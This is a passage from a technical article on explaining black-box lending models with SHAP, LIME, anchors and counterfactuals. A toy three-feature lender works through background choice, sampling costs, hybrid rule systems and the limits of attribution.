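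Only one set of values satisfies these axioms, as the toy lender shows. Suppose the background is a single applicant with A = B = C = 0, who scores 0.10. The scoring formula divides the 0.70 difference to be explained into three pieces: 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B, and 0.40 for having both. Additivity lets us treat each piece separately. Only A affects the first piece, so efficiency and the dummy axiom give A the whole 0.20. B gets its 0.10 in the same way. C does not affect the third piece, and A and B are interchangeable in it, so symmetry splits the 0.40 evenly between them. The totals are 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0 for C. The general proof also divides the problem into pieces that are nonzero only when certain features are all present.

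The even split of the 0.40 follows from the symmetry axiom and corresponds to nothing in the black box, which adds 0.40 for the combination and nothing for either half alone. Lundberg, Erion and Lee told 34 people about a patient whose risk had risen by 60 points because of a fever and a cough together, and asked them to divide the points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was half each, which is evidence that people find the convention plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model.

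The theorem also does not determine which background data to use. Shapley's formula gives a unique answer for each background, but two backgrounds can produce very different answers.

### Compared with whom?

The background can change the main reason for a refusal without any change to the model or the applicant. Here are the toy applicant's attributions for four backgrounds, with A and B independent in the first two:

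| Background | Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% have A, 50% have B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% have A, 10% have B | 0.326 | 0.042 | 0.432 | 0 |
| Nobody has A or B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Everybody has A, nobody has B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the first background, the missed payment is the main reason. With the second, high utilisation gets about ten times as much credit as the missed payment, because nearly everyone in that background has also missed one. In the last row the missed payment gets no credit, although removing it would lower the score by 0.60.

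All four rows are correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with an even smaller model, which multiplies two inputs. Changing only the reference point moves the attributions from an even split to the full amount for one input. They conclude that every attribution method depends on such assumptions and propose that researchers report them with the results. A lender's statement that "the missed payment contributed 0.25" is therefore incomplete without "compared with the average of all our applicants".

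Some backgrounds are bad choices. A common one sets every absent feature to zero, but zero can be an arbitrary code. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain a simple linear model's prediction for one man. His sex gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model always make the same predictions.

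A single average person is not much better as a reference, since with yes/no features this person might be half male and half female. The average person's score can also be the wrong baseline. If half of the toy lender's applicants had both problems and half had neither, their average score would be 0.45, but a fictional applicant with "half a missed payment" and "half high utilisation" would score 0.35.

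Averaging over many real examples is therefore more common. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), an astronomy paper, reports that the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 examples. The researchers used 250 and found that using more did not make their results more reliable, though that may not hold for other data.

To save computing time, some users summarise the data with a few cluster centres instead of drawing examples at random. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues recommend this for small backgrounds because the clusters better represent the whole range of the data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, object that the clusters form a different background and so change the question being answered. Both can be right, since clustering makes results more consistent across repeated runs, but those results may differ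 considerably from what the full data would give.

A broad background also makes SHAP less local than commonly thought. *VARSHAP* (2025) reports an experiment that changed how features related to the outcome in one group of cases. For a point far from that group, one feature's SHAP attribution then went from positive to negative. *VARSHAP* treats this as a flaw in SHAP, and it is one if the user wants to know what matters near the input. But an attribution that compares the input with the whole population has to change when part of that population changes.

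One remedy is to choose background examples that resemble the case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual energy-use readings. The lender could compare a refused applicant with similar people who got loans. But feature values that the applicant shares with the whole background always get a score of zero under this kind of filling-in, so a background of people very like the applicant would leave almost nothing to explain.

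### Sampling with KernelSHAP

The formula needs a value for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Three features have eight subsets, while 20 have more than a million. Each subset requires one run of the model for every background example, so with 100 examples and 20 features, a single explanation would take about 105 million runs.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, reduces this by sampling. It relies on a link with LIME. Both methods fit a linear formula to a model's outputs, and Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values if it uses every subset, drops the complexity penalty and weights each subset by

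weight = (M − 1) / [(M choose s) × s × (M − s)]

where s is the number of features that keep their original values. When s is 0 or M, the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match the baseline and the actual score exactly.

LIME's weights fall steadily as a copy becomes less like the original, whereas KernelSHAP's are largest when nearly all the features are present or nearly all are absent. With 15 features, a subset with only one present gets 1,716 times the weight of a subset with seven. Subsets near the extremes help separate the features' effects because they show what one feature does alone or how the model's output changes without it.

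*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes how the sampling works:

1. Draw a subset size s, with probability proportional to 1/[s(M − s)].
2. Choose a random subset of that size.
3. Keep the input's values for the features in the subset, fill in the others from the background, and average the model's outputs.
4. After many draws, fit the linear formula and report its coefficients.

The sampling error comes from interactions between features. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if each feature adds the same amount whatever else is known, KernelSHAP's answer is exact once it has drawn enough different subsets to separate the features. With interactions such as the toy lender's 0.40AB, the answer depends on which subsets are drawn. Drawing subsets in complementary pairs, so that the features present in one are absent from the other, makes the estimates more accurate. *PolySHAP* (2026)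 explains why by proving that this pairing is equivalent to adding terms for pairs of features to the regression.

KernelSHAP is still slow. Hwang and colleagues explained predictions for 9,000 people in a credit dataset with ten features, using up to 1,024 subsets and 100 background examples. This took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per person. A lender could wait that long to explain an individual refusal, but each repeat to check whether the explanation changes would take just as long.

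### Exact computation with TreeSHAP

Many black-box models for tabular data are large collections of decision trees. For these, Lundberg, Erion and Lee developed TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees instead of sampling subsets of features.

The calculation of a tree's average output for one subset of known features starts at the top of the tree. Where the tree splits on a known feature, the calculation follows the applicant's branch. Where it splits on an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. Suppose a tree splits on A first and then B, and only A is known for the toy applicant. The calculation follows the "missed payment" branch and then averages the two outcomes below it. If half of the training cases there have high utilisation, the result is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55.

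Repeating this for every subset would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once, tracking the proportion of subsets of each size that reaches each leaf. With T trees, at most L leaves per tree, M features and a maximum depth of D, this reduces the number of steps from the order of T × L × 2^M to T × L × D². Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

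"Exact" here means that TreeSHAP calculates the Shapley values without sampling error. The values are still attributions that split interactions evenly, and the comparison behind them depends on how absent features are treated, which differs between TreeSHAP's two versions. The path-dependent version uses the training counts stored in the tree, as in the calculation above. The interventional version fills in absent features from a separate background, like KernelSHAP. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated, so a developer who reports only "TreeSHAP values" has not specified which comparison was made.

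### When features go together

Missed payments and short credit histories may well occur together in real data, which makes it less clear how to fill in an absent feature. Marginal filling-in takes the absent features from anyone in the background data, regardless of the applicant's known features. Conditional filling-in takes them only from people who match the applicant on the known features. Some papers call the resulting values "interventional" and "observational", respectively. The two agree when features are independent.

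Suppose that in the toy lender's background data, half the people have both a missed payment and a short history, the other half have neither, and utilisation is independent of both.

| Filling-in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.117 | 0.217 | 0.117 |

With conditional filling-in, knowing that the applicant has a short history also reveals the missed payment. The average score therefore rises from 0.35 to 0.55 once either is known, and the two features share the credit for that rise. High utilisation becomes the largest contributor, and the short history gets more than half as much credit as utilisation, although the black box does not use history length.

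Marginal filling-in correctly gives C zero, but only by running the black box on inputs that combine the applicant's short history with clean payment records from the background, where nobody has both. This is harmless in the toy lender, where the formula ignores C. But a real black box has not been trained on such people, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) warns that marginal averaging forces a model to extrapolate to inputs with little or no training data. *RelShap* (2026) identifies the same problem in KernelSHAP's default setting. When this happens, the attributions depend partly on outputs that the model would never produce in use.

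Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but to make the calculation practical they assumed that features were independent, which gives marginal averages instead. Researchers once saw the marginal values as an easy approximation of the conditional ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) recounts that some later argued marginal values were better in their own right, because a feature the model doesn't use always gets zero.

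Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they describe what the model does with its inputs, while conditional values, which describe what each feature reveals about the output, directly or through other features, are "true to the data".

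They tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a linear model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, and changed up to ten features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is the amount by which the output would change if the feature moved to its average, and the test measured exactly that. The experiment illustrates well what marginal values mean, but it is weak evidence that they would help real applicants, who cannot simply change their features to the average.

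Conditional values did better when the goal was to learn about the world. The same researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would not want to discard one just because the model relied on a closely related gene.

Conditional values may also help to uncover hidden discrimination. Using health data on 25,535 people, the 2020 study trained a model to predict death within five years without body mass index as an input. Conditional values still gave the index credit because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. A lender could similarly check whether its model uses stand-ins for a protected characteristic that it left out. However, Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such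 as checking correlations directly, can also find such stand-ins.

Conditional values are also much harder to calculate. The 2022 survey gives the example of someone who is 5.879 feet tall. The data may contain nobody else of exactly that height. Researchers can instead use people of similar height, assume that the data follow a bell curve, or estimate the missing values with another machine-learning model, which would make the explanation of one black box depend on a second. The survey considers this last approach the most promising but says that its accuracy is difficult to check.

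For a refused applicant, marginal values are the better default, since the applicant wants to know what this lender's model did with their data. But the developer should check how many of the filled-in inputs could describe real people. Conditional values suit a researcher studying the data or an auditor looking for proxy variables. They would mislead the applicant in the toy example by suggesting that a short credit history had counted against them.

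### Anchors and counterfactuals

An attribution does not show which other inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether reviews are positive. LIME correctly gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", but a reader who expected "not" to have a positive weight in other sentences too would be wrong about "not good".

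Their alternative is to explain a prediction by a rule, which they call an anchor. They require the black box to give the same output on at least 95% of altered inputs that satisfy the rule. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, running the model on random examples to estimate which condition makes the output most predictable. It stops when the samples give enough statistical confidence that the rule meets the 95% requirement. If several rules qualify, the search picks the one that applies to the most inputs. For a model of LendingClub loans, one anchor for predicting a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or lower.

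For the toy applicant, "missed a payment" is not an anchor if half of the altered inputs have high utilisation, because the black box then declines only half of the people who match. "Missed a payment and has high utilisation" is an anchor, because the black box declines everyone who matches. This rule is more useful than a pair of attributions to someone who wants to know when the lender refuses people, but because the threshold is 95%, an anchor may not be a sufficient explanation. Anchors also depend on how the altered inputs are generated. If 96% of them had a missed payment, "has high utilisation" would be an anchor on its own, even though the lender approves everyone with high utilisation and no missed payment. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin add that anchors for borderline cases may need to be longer.

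Counterfactual explanations are another alternative. They are usually produced by searching for a small change to the input that reverses the decision. For the toy applicant, either low utilisation or a clean payment record would reverse it. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual needs no background data, and the lender can confirm it by running the black box once on the changed input. However, it doesn't show how much each feature contributed, and the same decision may have many counterfactuals.

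## How are LIME and SHAP used on the cases the rules do not cover?

Wang and Lin suggested using their hybrid model as a "pre-step for a black-box explainer". The cases the rules cover then get an exact explanation, and only the others rely on an approximate one from a tool such as LIME or SHAP.

Using the rules first also saves computing time. In the credit experiment by Hwang and colleagues, KernelSHAP took nearly ten seconds per person. At that speed, explaining 100,000 predictions would take about 11.6 days. If rules covered 71.6% of cases, as in Wang and Lin's census model, explaining the remaining 28,400 would take about 3.3 days.

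Wang and Lin suggested the combination in passing but ran no explainer in their experiments. Hardly anyone seems to have tested it since. Quesada, del Jesus and González (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, survey more than 20 hybrid designs but describe no test of rules followed by LIME or SHAP on the remaining cases. The available evidence comes from studies of related problems, and the toy lender example can show where the combination might go wrong.

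### One uncovered case, step by step

Wang and Lin did not spell out a procedure. For the refused applicant with A = B = C = 1, a careful lender could do the following:

1. Record why no rule applied. The only rule approves people with no missed payments and low utilisation, and this applicant meets neither condition.
2. Run the black box and record the score (0.80), the threshold for refusal (0.50) and the version of the model.
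3. Compute the attribution and record the settings. Compared with the average applicant, SHAP gives 0.25 to the missed payment, 0.20 to high utilisation and 0 to the short history.
4. Check the attribution against the black box by changing one fact at a time. Without the missed payment the score is 0.20, with low utilisation it is 0.30, and with a longer history it stays at 0.80.
5. Label the attribution as approximate and state the comparison behind it.

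The first two steps produce exact facts about the decision. The fourth step would reveal the error if an explanation wrongly attributed the score to the short history, but it can miss features that substitute for each other. If either problem alone were enough to push the score to 0.80, removing just one would not change the score, and both would look irrelevant.

The label matters more here than it would for a lender with no rules, because some of this lender's customers receive a rule they can rely on completely. A customer who receives an attribution in the same kind of letter may trust it just as much.

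### Explaining the black box or the whole system

The lender can have LIME and SHAP run their altered copies of the applicant through the black box alone or through the whole system, including the rules. The black box and the whole system give this applicant the same score, but some altered copies match a rule, and the two can score those copies differently.

The rules and the black box can be expected to disagree on some cases, because some rules correct the black box's mistakes. If developers train the rules first and then specialise the black box on the remaining cases, as Ferry and colleagues do, its scores for covered cases may also be poor. The rules decide the covered cases, so those scores don't affect any decisions, but they can still distort the explanations of other cases.

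Suppose the toy lender's black box gives a score of 0.90, not 0.10, to people with A = 0 and B = 0. The rule still approves them. To explain the whole system, the lender needs a number for the rule's approvals, and it uses 0.10, the share of these people who defaulted in the past. The refused applicant's attributions are then:

| Function explained | Score when A = 0 and B = 0 | SHAP: A | SHAP: B | LIME: A | LIME: B |
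|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Whole system | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Explaining the black box alone makes both problems look less important, only because of a score the lender never uses. LIME's numbers fall by 0.16 even though the copies that match the rule carry only 4% of the weight.

With LIME, the lender can discard copies that match a rule. A linear formula then fits the three remaining combinations exactly, with coefficients of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B. If the black box is a random forest, the lender can instead put the rules at the top of every tree and run TreeSHAP on the modified forest. This explains the whole system without sampling error, but each rule makes the trees larger.

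The lender can also explain the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. It then does not have to invent a score for the rule's approvals. SHAP gives 0.375 to each problem, because the lender refuses only people who have both. But these numbers don't reflect how far the applicant was from the threshold.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. They point out that a lender might accept a risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough, so the reasons for a high risk score need not be reasons for a refusal. In the toy example, a missed payment raises the score of someone with low utilisation from 0.10 to 0.30, but they get the loan either way.

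A refused applicant is asking about the lender's decision, so it is better to explain the whole system, with the rules and black box together. A developer looking for faults in the black box should explain it alone, but leave out the altered copies of the case that match a rule.

### Which applicants to compare with

SHAP also needs background data, and a lender that explains only uncovered cases might draw that data from the same cases. In the toy example, the three remaining combinations of A and B are equally common, so the baseline becomes (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.433.

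| Background | Baseline | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Uncovered applicants | 0.433 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Uncovered applicants who got the loan | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both attributions are lower in the second row because the comparison no longer includes the people with clean records and low utilisation. The third row compares the applicant with people the black box approved. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) supports this kind of choice, arguing that the background should fit the contrast the user has in mind. Someone who asks "Why was I refused when others in my position were not?" is asking for the comparison in the third row.

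If SHAP's background contains only uncovered cases, the attribution can hide the feature that sent the applicant to the black box. Suppose the lender's rule were "approve if A = 0". Every uncovered applicant would then have a missed payment, so SHAP would give the missed payment zero and high utilisation 0.25. These values are correct as a comparison among uncovered applicants, but they don't show that the refused applicant would have got the loan with a clean payment record. The lender can prevent this misunderstanding by reporting the failed rule next to the attribution, which is a good reason to keep the first step of the procedure.

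Restricting the background to uncovered applicants doesn't prevent SHAP from creating copies that the rules cover, either. For an applicant with a missed payment and low utilisation, SHAP sometimes keeps the low utilisation and fills in a clean payment record from another uncovered applicant. The resulting copy matches the lender's actual rule, although neither applicant does.

There is some evidence that narrower backgrounds help. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex dropped out, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Attributions with the matched background also did substantially better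 in a test that replaced older men's features, in order of importance, with the group average. However, the test used the same comparison group, which gave those attributions an advantage.

The energy study described earlier, *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, is closer to the lender's situation because it explains only unusual cases. Its matched backgrounds made the explanations about 38% less variable on average across five datasets and ten models. Less variable explanations are easier to defend, but the reduction is not evidence that they were more faithful. It is partly automatic, because backgrounds made up of similar examples differ less from one another by chance.

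For most refused applicants, the whole population is the safer default background, because the explanation then still includes the features that the rules test. The narrower background is useful as a second comparison if the lender says who is in it.

### Are uncovered cases harder to explain?

The cases the rules do not cover tend to be harder to predict. It would be worrying if LIME and SHAP were also least reliable on these cases, because these are the only ones for which the lender needs an explainer.

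Some results suggest that the cases the rules do not cover are more complicated. In Wang and Lin's data on young people exposed to violence, two rules with seven conditions in total were enough for 80% of cases, while simple models that also handled the remaining 20% were much larger and less accurate. But this shows only that it is hard to find one short description that holds for all the remaining cases. LIME's description only has to hold near one case, which is a much weaker requirement.

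Rules can also leave cases uncovered that aren't hard to explain. Suppose a black box's risk score depends only on whether debt exceeds half of income, and by how much. Rules that test debt and income separately can only approximate this boundary in steps, so a short list of rules would leave many cases near it uncovered. A linear formula can describe the score there exactly, and LIME could find it if it used the raw numbers instead of bins. In other cases, the outcome may be close to random, so no rule predicts it well, but the black box's score may still be a simple function of the inputs.

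In the toy lender, LIME's usual measure of fit is higher for the uncovered cases than for the covered one. With the same weights as before, the linear surrogate accounts for 91% to 95% of the weighted variation in scores around the three uncovered combinations, but only 81% around the covered one. Its average squared error is the same around all four, but the scores vary less around the covered combination, so the error is a larger share of the variation there.

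No published study seems to have compared how faithful LIME or SHAP is on covered and uncovered cases of the same hybrid model. A lender could measure this on its own data by running the explainer on samples of both, and should compare errors both in score units and as percentages of variation.

### Turning attributions into new rules

If many uncovered cases have similar attributions, a new rule may cover them. The toy lender would notice that SHAP attributes every refusal to both A and B, and could add the rule "decline if A = 1 and B = 1". Coverage would rise from 25% to 50% without changing anyone's outcome.

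Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, automate this kind of search. Their method handles each predicted outcome separately:

1. Run LIME, KernelSHAP or another explainer on a sample of cases, and keep the features that account for more than 1% of each explanation.
2. Find sets of features that are often important together.
3. For each set, find the smallest range of values that contains the cases in question. If the range also includes cases with a different prediction, use a small decision tree to split it.
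4. Choose a few of these ranges that together cover all the sampled cases, and write them as rules.

They tested it on 700 neural networks across 14 datasets, and it failed to produce usable rules for only 13. On a home-equity credit dataset, it needed about 14 rules on average, and these agreed with the black box in 89% of the cases they covered. Anchors needed about 68 rules for the same level of agreement.

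The choice of explainer affected the rules. For one network that predicted whether people would donate blood, the LIME-based rule for a donation used how recently someone had donated and how much blood they had given. The rule based on Integrated Gradients, a method that uses a neural network's internal gradients, used only the amount. The two sets of rules matched the network's predictions almost equally well, so how well they matched could not show which features the network relied on.

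Müller and colleagues ran their method on all kinds of cases and used the rules only to describe the black box. A rule that agrees with the black box on 89% of the cases it matches is wrong about the rest, or about one in nine. If a lender adds that rule to its hybrid model, the rule decides all the cases it matches. It then explains each decision exactly, but about one person in nine may get a different decision than the black box would have given. The lender therefore has to test the rule against real outcomes, such as who repaid, and not just against the black box.

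It is also unclear whether the extra step of computing attributions is worthwhile. Müller and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of building rules from explanations, but not with an ordinary rule-learning algorithm, which the lender could run directly on the uncovered cases.

### Finding exceptions and involving people

Attributions can also help a developer see where a general rule stops working. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2025), in *A Hybrid Human-Centric approach to combining Rule-based and Attribute based Explanations*, trained a random forest to recognise fishing vessels' activities from their movements. The forest was 97% accurate but contained 9,939 distinct rules, so they used SHAP to decide which ones to look at. For one measure of the shape of a vessel's route, values below about 0.2 pointed to trawling, values above 0.3 pointed to ordinary forward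 movement, and values in between gave mixed evidence. A developer writing a rule from this measure could leave the middle range to the black box.

SHAP also changed how the researchers read the rules. Distance from port appeared in many rules that predicted forward movement, but its SHAP values were low. They think it mostly served to filter out vessels near a port. *XALIGN* (2026) similarly displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME beside the rules, so a user can see where the methods disagree. In both projects, the rules and the attributions describe the same model, so neither project tests an explainer on cases the rules do not cover.

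A developer can also write exceptions into the rules themselves, in the form "approve, unless...". *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) combines such rules with black boxes for medical predictions and reports better accuracy. It also warns that many exceptions may cause overfitting, and that the rules varied with how the researchers split the data. When the black box is confident and correct, the rules typically don't change its output, but the system still records a rule-based explanation, which is only post-hoc even if the rule is perfectly readable.

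The lender can also send a case to a person when the explanation fits badly. It might do this when LIME's surrogate and the black box score an applicant on opposite sides of the threshold. A bad fit means the explanation is unreliable, but the prediction may still be right, so the reviewer should judge the application itself and not simply overrule the model. The percentage of variation the surrogate explains would be a poor trigger on its own, because in the toy lender example it would flag the easiest applicants first.

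In *Augmenting Intelligence*, Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun (2025) call experts "Exception Handlers". These experts write rules for unusual cases in advance instead of reviewing individual decisions. The task was to predict which customers would leave a company. A learning algorithm found rules for customers likely to stay, and experts wrote rules for customers likely to leave, such as those who paid more than 20 days late. Customers who matched neither kind of rule went into a default category. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict both the outcome and the category of explanation.

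| System | Expert rules | Outcome and explanation both correct |
|---|---|---|
| Automated rules only | 0 | 75.15% |
| Hybrid | 3 | 90.05% |
| Experts only | 8 | 92.90% |
| Hybrid | 4 | 94.00% |

The algorithm mostly found reasons why customers stay. Krukrubo and colleagues suggest that satisfied customers resemble one another, while each customer who leaves has a more specific reason. If lending works the same way, each new rule for the uncovered cases will cover only a few people.

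These numbers come from a single dataset in which about 56% of the training customers left, but Krukrubo and colleagues note that the share is often below 5% in practice. An explanation counts as "correct" here if it matches the category assigned by the rules, even if the classifier made its prediction for a different reason. The hybrid with four expert rules may also have had an easier task than the system with eight, because it had fewer risk categories to tell apart. The study used neither LIME nor SHAP, so it supports involving experts in uncovered cases but does not test the pre-step proposal.

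### Offering no explanation

Frost and colleagues would leave the cases the rules do not cover unexplained. They doubt that post-hoc explanations are faithful, and write that "it's not clear what these ostensible explanations really mean". Under their approach, everyone who receives an explanation can rely on it.

The downside of leaving uncovered cases unexplained depends on how many there are. Across their 13 datasets, nearly a third of test cases on average would get no explanation. Some demographic groups may also be affected more than others, given the coverage gaps that Jabbar Zare and colleagues found.

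A lender that distrusts attributions can still give uncovered applicants some information about their decisions. The toy lender could write, "No approval rule applied to you. Our model gave you a risk score of 0.80, and we decline at 0.50 or above. With low credit utilisation and everything else the same, your score would have been 0.30." Every statement in this letter is exact, and the lender can verify the last one by running the black box once. The letter omits how much each of the two problems contributed to the score. Only that information would have required SHAP, and the applicant may not need it.

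## What can an attribution not tell you about a black box?

The toy applicant's SHAP values understated how much the score would fall without each problem. Even a perfectly calculated attribution can also mislead a reader about whether a feature matters or which way it moves the score.

### Two false inferences

Suppose a model has a single feature, x, and the background data is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Because x is the only feature, SHAP gives it the whole difference between the model's output and its average output over that data.

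Suppose the model is f(x) = x and its average output is 0. At x = 0 the output is also 0, so the attribution is 0. The output still moves one for one with x, so an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that x doesn't matter here.

Now suppose the model is f(x) = 1 − |x|, which peaks at x = 0. Its average output is 0.5. At x = 0.2 the output is 0.8, so the attribution is +0.3. Raising x to 0.3 lowers the output to 0.7, though a reader might infer from the positive attribution that it would raise the output.

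Other models would get the same attributions but behave in the opposite way. The model −x also gets 0 at x = 0, and the model 1.5x also gets +0.3 at x = 0.2. You can't tell from either number whether the output would go up or down if x increased.

Researchers do make these inferences. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point to a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

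### Why SHAP can do no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the baseline and the attributions add up to the model's output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal filling-in have both properties.

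They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model near one input, for example that the output rises with a feature (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). A test is any procedure that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null. Two numbers measure how good it is:

- **Specificity:** the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null, over all models for which it is true.
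- **Sensitivity:** the lowest probability of correctly rejecting the null, over all models for which the alternative is true.

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both. Someone who always rejects scores 0 and 1. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear method can do better than this:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof relies on the average output depending on what the model does far from the input. The earlier model, 1 − |x|, could stay the same for positive x but, for negative x, become a line that climbs from 1 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = −1. The average output would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, so the attribution at x = 0.2 would drop from +0.3 to 0, although nothing near the input would have changed. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. So for any two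 hypotheses, there are two models that behave differently and get identical attributions.

The theorem assumes that some background values lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough to take any shape there, as neural networks of ordinary size are. It also assumes that features vary over a range, so it does not cover the toy lender's three yes/no facts.

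Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so attributions could still be right about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also averaged over a family of simple models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time if x averages zero over the background, as their proof assumes, and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1. For example, x² − x is rising at x = 1, but its attribution there is −0.75 if x² averages 0.75 over the background.

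### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether real networks have the same problem. They used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and asked, for 20 test inputs, whether raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 altered copies of the input, in which the feature varied by up to 10% of its range in each direction.

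SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the network's gradient did much better in some of the tabular tests, but on the images no method did much better than guessing.

These questions were about small changes, whereas SHAP compares an input with the whole background. In a sense, the experiment tested SHAP on a task it does not do, although many people use it for that task. The experiment's version of LIME also had an advantage over the standard software, because it used raw numbers instead of bins and sampled only close to the input.

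### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model to answer it. They calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε.

Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature. If it does move by ε somewhere in the range, it must differ from its original value over a stretch at least ε/L wide. One random trial lands in that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ), so the chance that n trials all miss it is at most

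(1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Each trial has at least a 20% chance of finding the effect if L = 1, the feature may change by 5%, and the developer cares about a 1% change in output. A dozen trials would find it at least 93% of the time. There are no false alarms, because a feature that never changes the output will not change it in any trial.

The published formula uses a stretch twice as wide, which is right unless the largest movement is at the edge of the range. Bilodeau and colleagues use that formula to estimate that testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing for an effect confined to a corner of the range would take far more runs. Even so, 20,000 is fewer than the 102,400 runs per person that KernelSHAP could use in the credit experiment by Hwang and colleagues.

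The main weakness is that developers rarely know L. A random forest has no such limit because its output moves in jumps. Random trials could then miss an effect confined to a very narrow band. Direct querying also requires someone to think of the question first. An attribution may still help a developer decide which features to ask about.

### What is proved about LIME's coefficients

LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular total, so the theorem does not cover them. Garreau and von Luxburg studied these coefficients in two papers. One of them, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proves that when the black box is a linear formula and LIME uses enough copies, LIME's coefficients are proportional to those of the black box, and features the formula does not use get zero.

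The constant of proportionality depends on the bins and can be negative. With a single feature, the standard software's coefficient is the average output in the input's own bin minus the average output in the other three. It correctly compares the bins but does not measure the slope. For f(x) = x with the same background as before, the bins meet at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. An input at −0.2 falls in a bin where the output averages −0.25, and the other bins average about 0.08. LIME's coefficient is therefore about −0.33, although the output rises with x. For 1 − |x| at x = 0.2, the coefficient is about +0.33, which could lead a reader to the same false inference as SHAP's value.

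*Explaining the Explainer* proves that changing one of LIME's parameters can make an important feature disappear from the explanation, and that the surrogate's error near the input generally stays above zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* finds artefacts that can make the explanation misleading for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do. This matters for a lender whose black box is a random forest, since a random forest is made up of decision trees.

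### Credit for facts the lender never checked

An attribution can also assign importance to a feature that could not have affected the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a three-feature example that fits a second invented lender. This lender approves only existing customers with a good account record and new customers with a good outside credit score.

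Consider an existing customer with a bad account record and a good outside score. The lender refuses this person and would have done so whatever the outside score was. If all eight combinations of facts are equally common in the background, and approval counts as 1, the attributions are:

| Fact about the applicant | SHAP | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Bad account record | −0.375 | 0.5 |
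| Good outside score | +0.125 | 0 |

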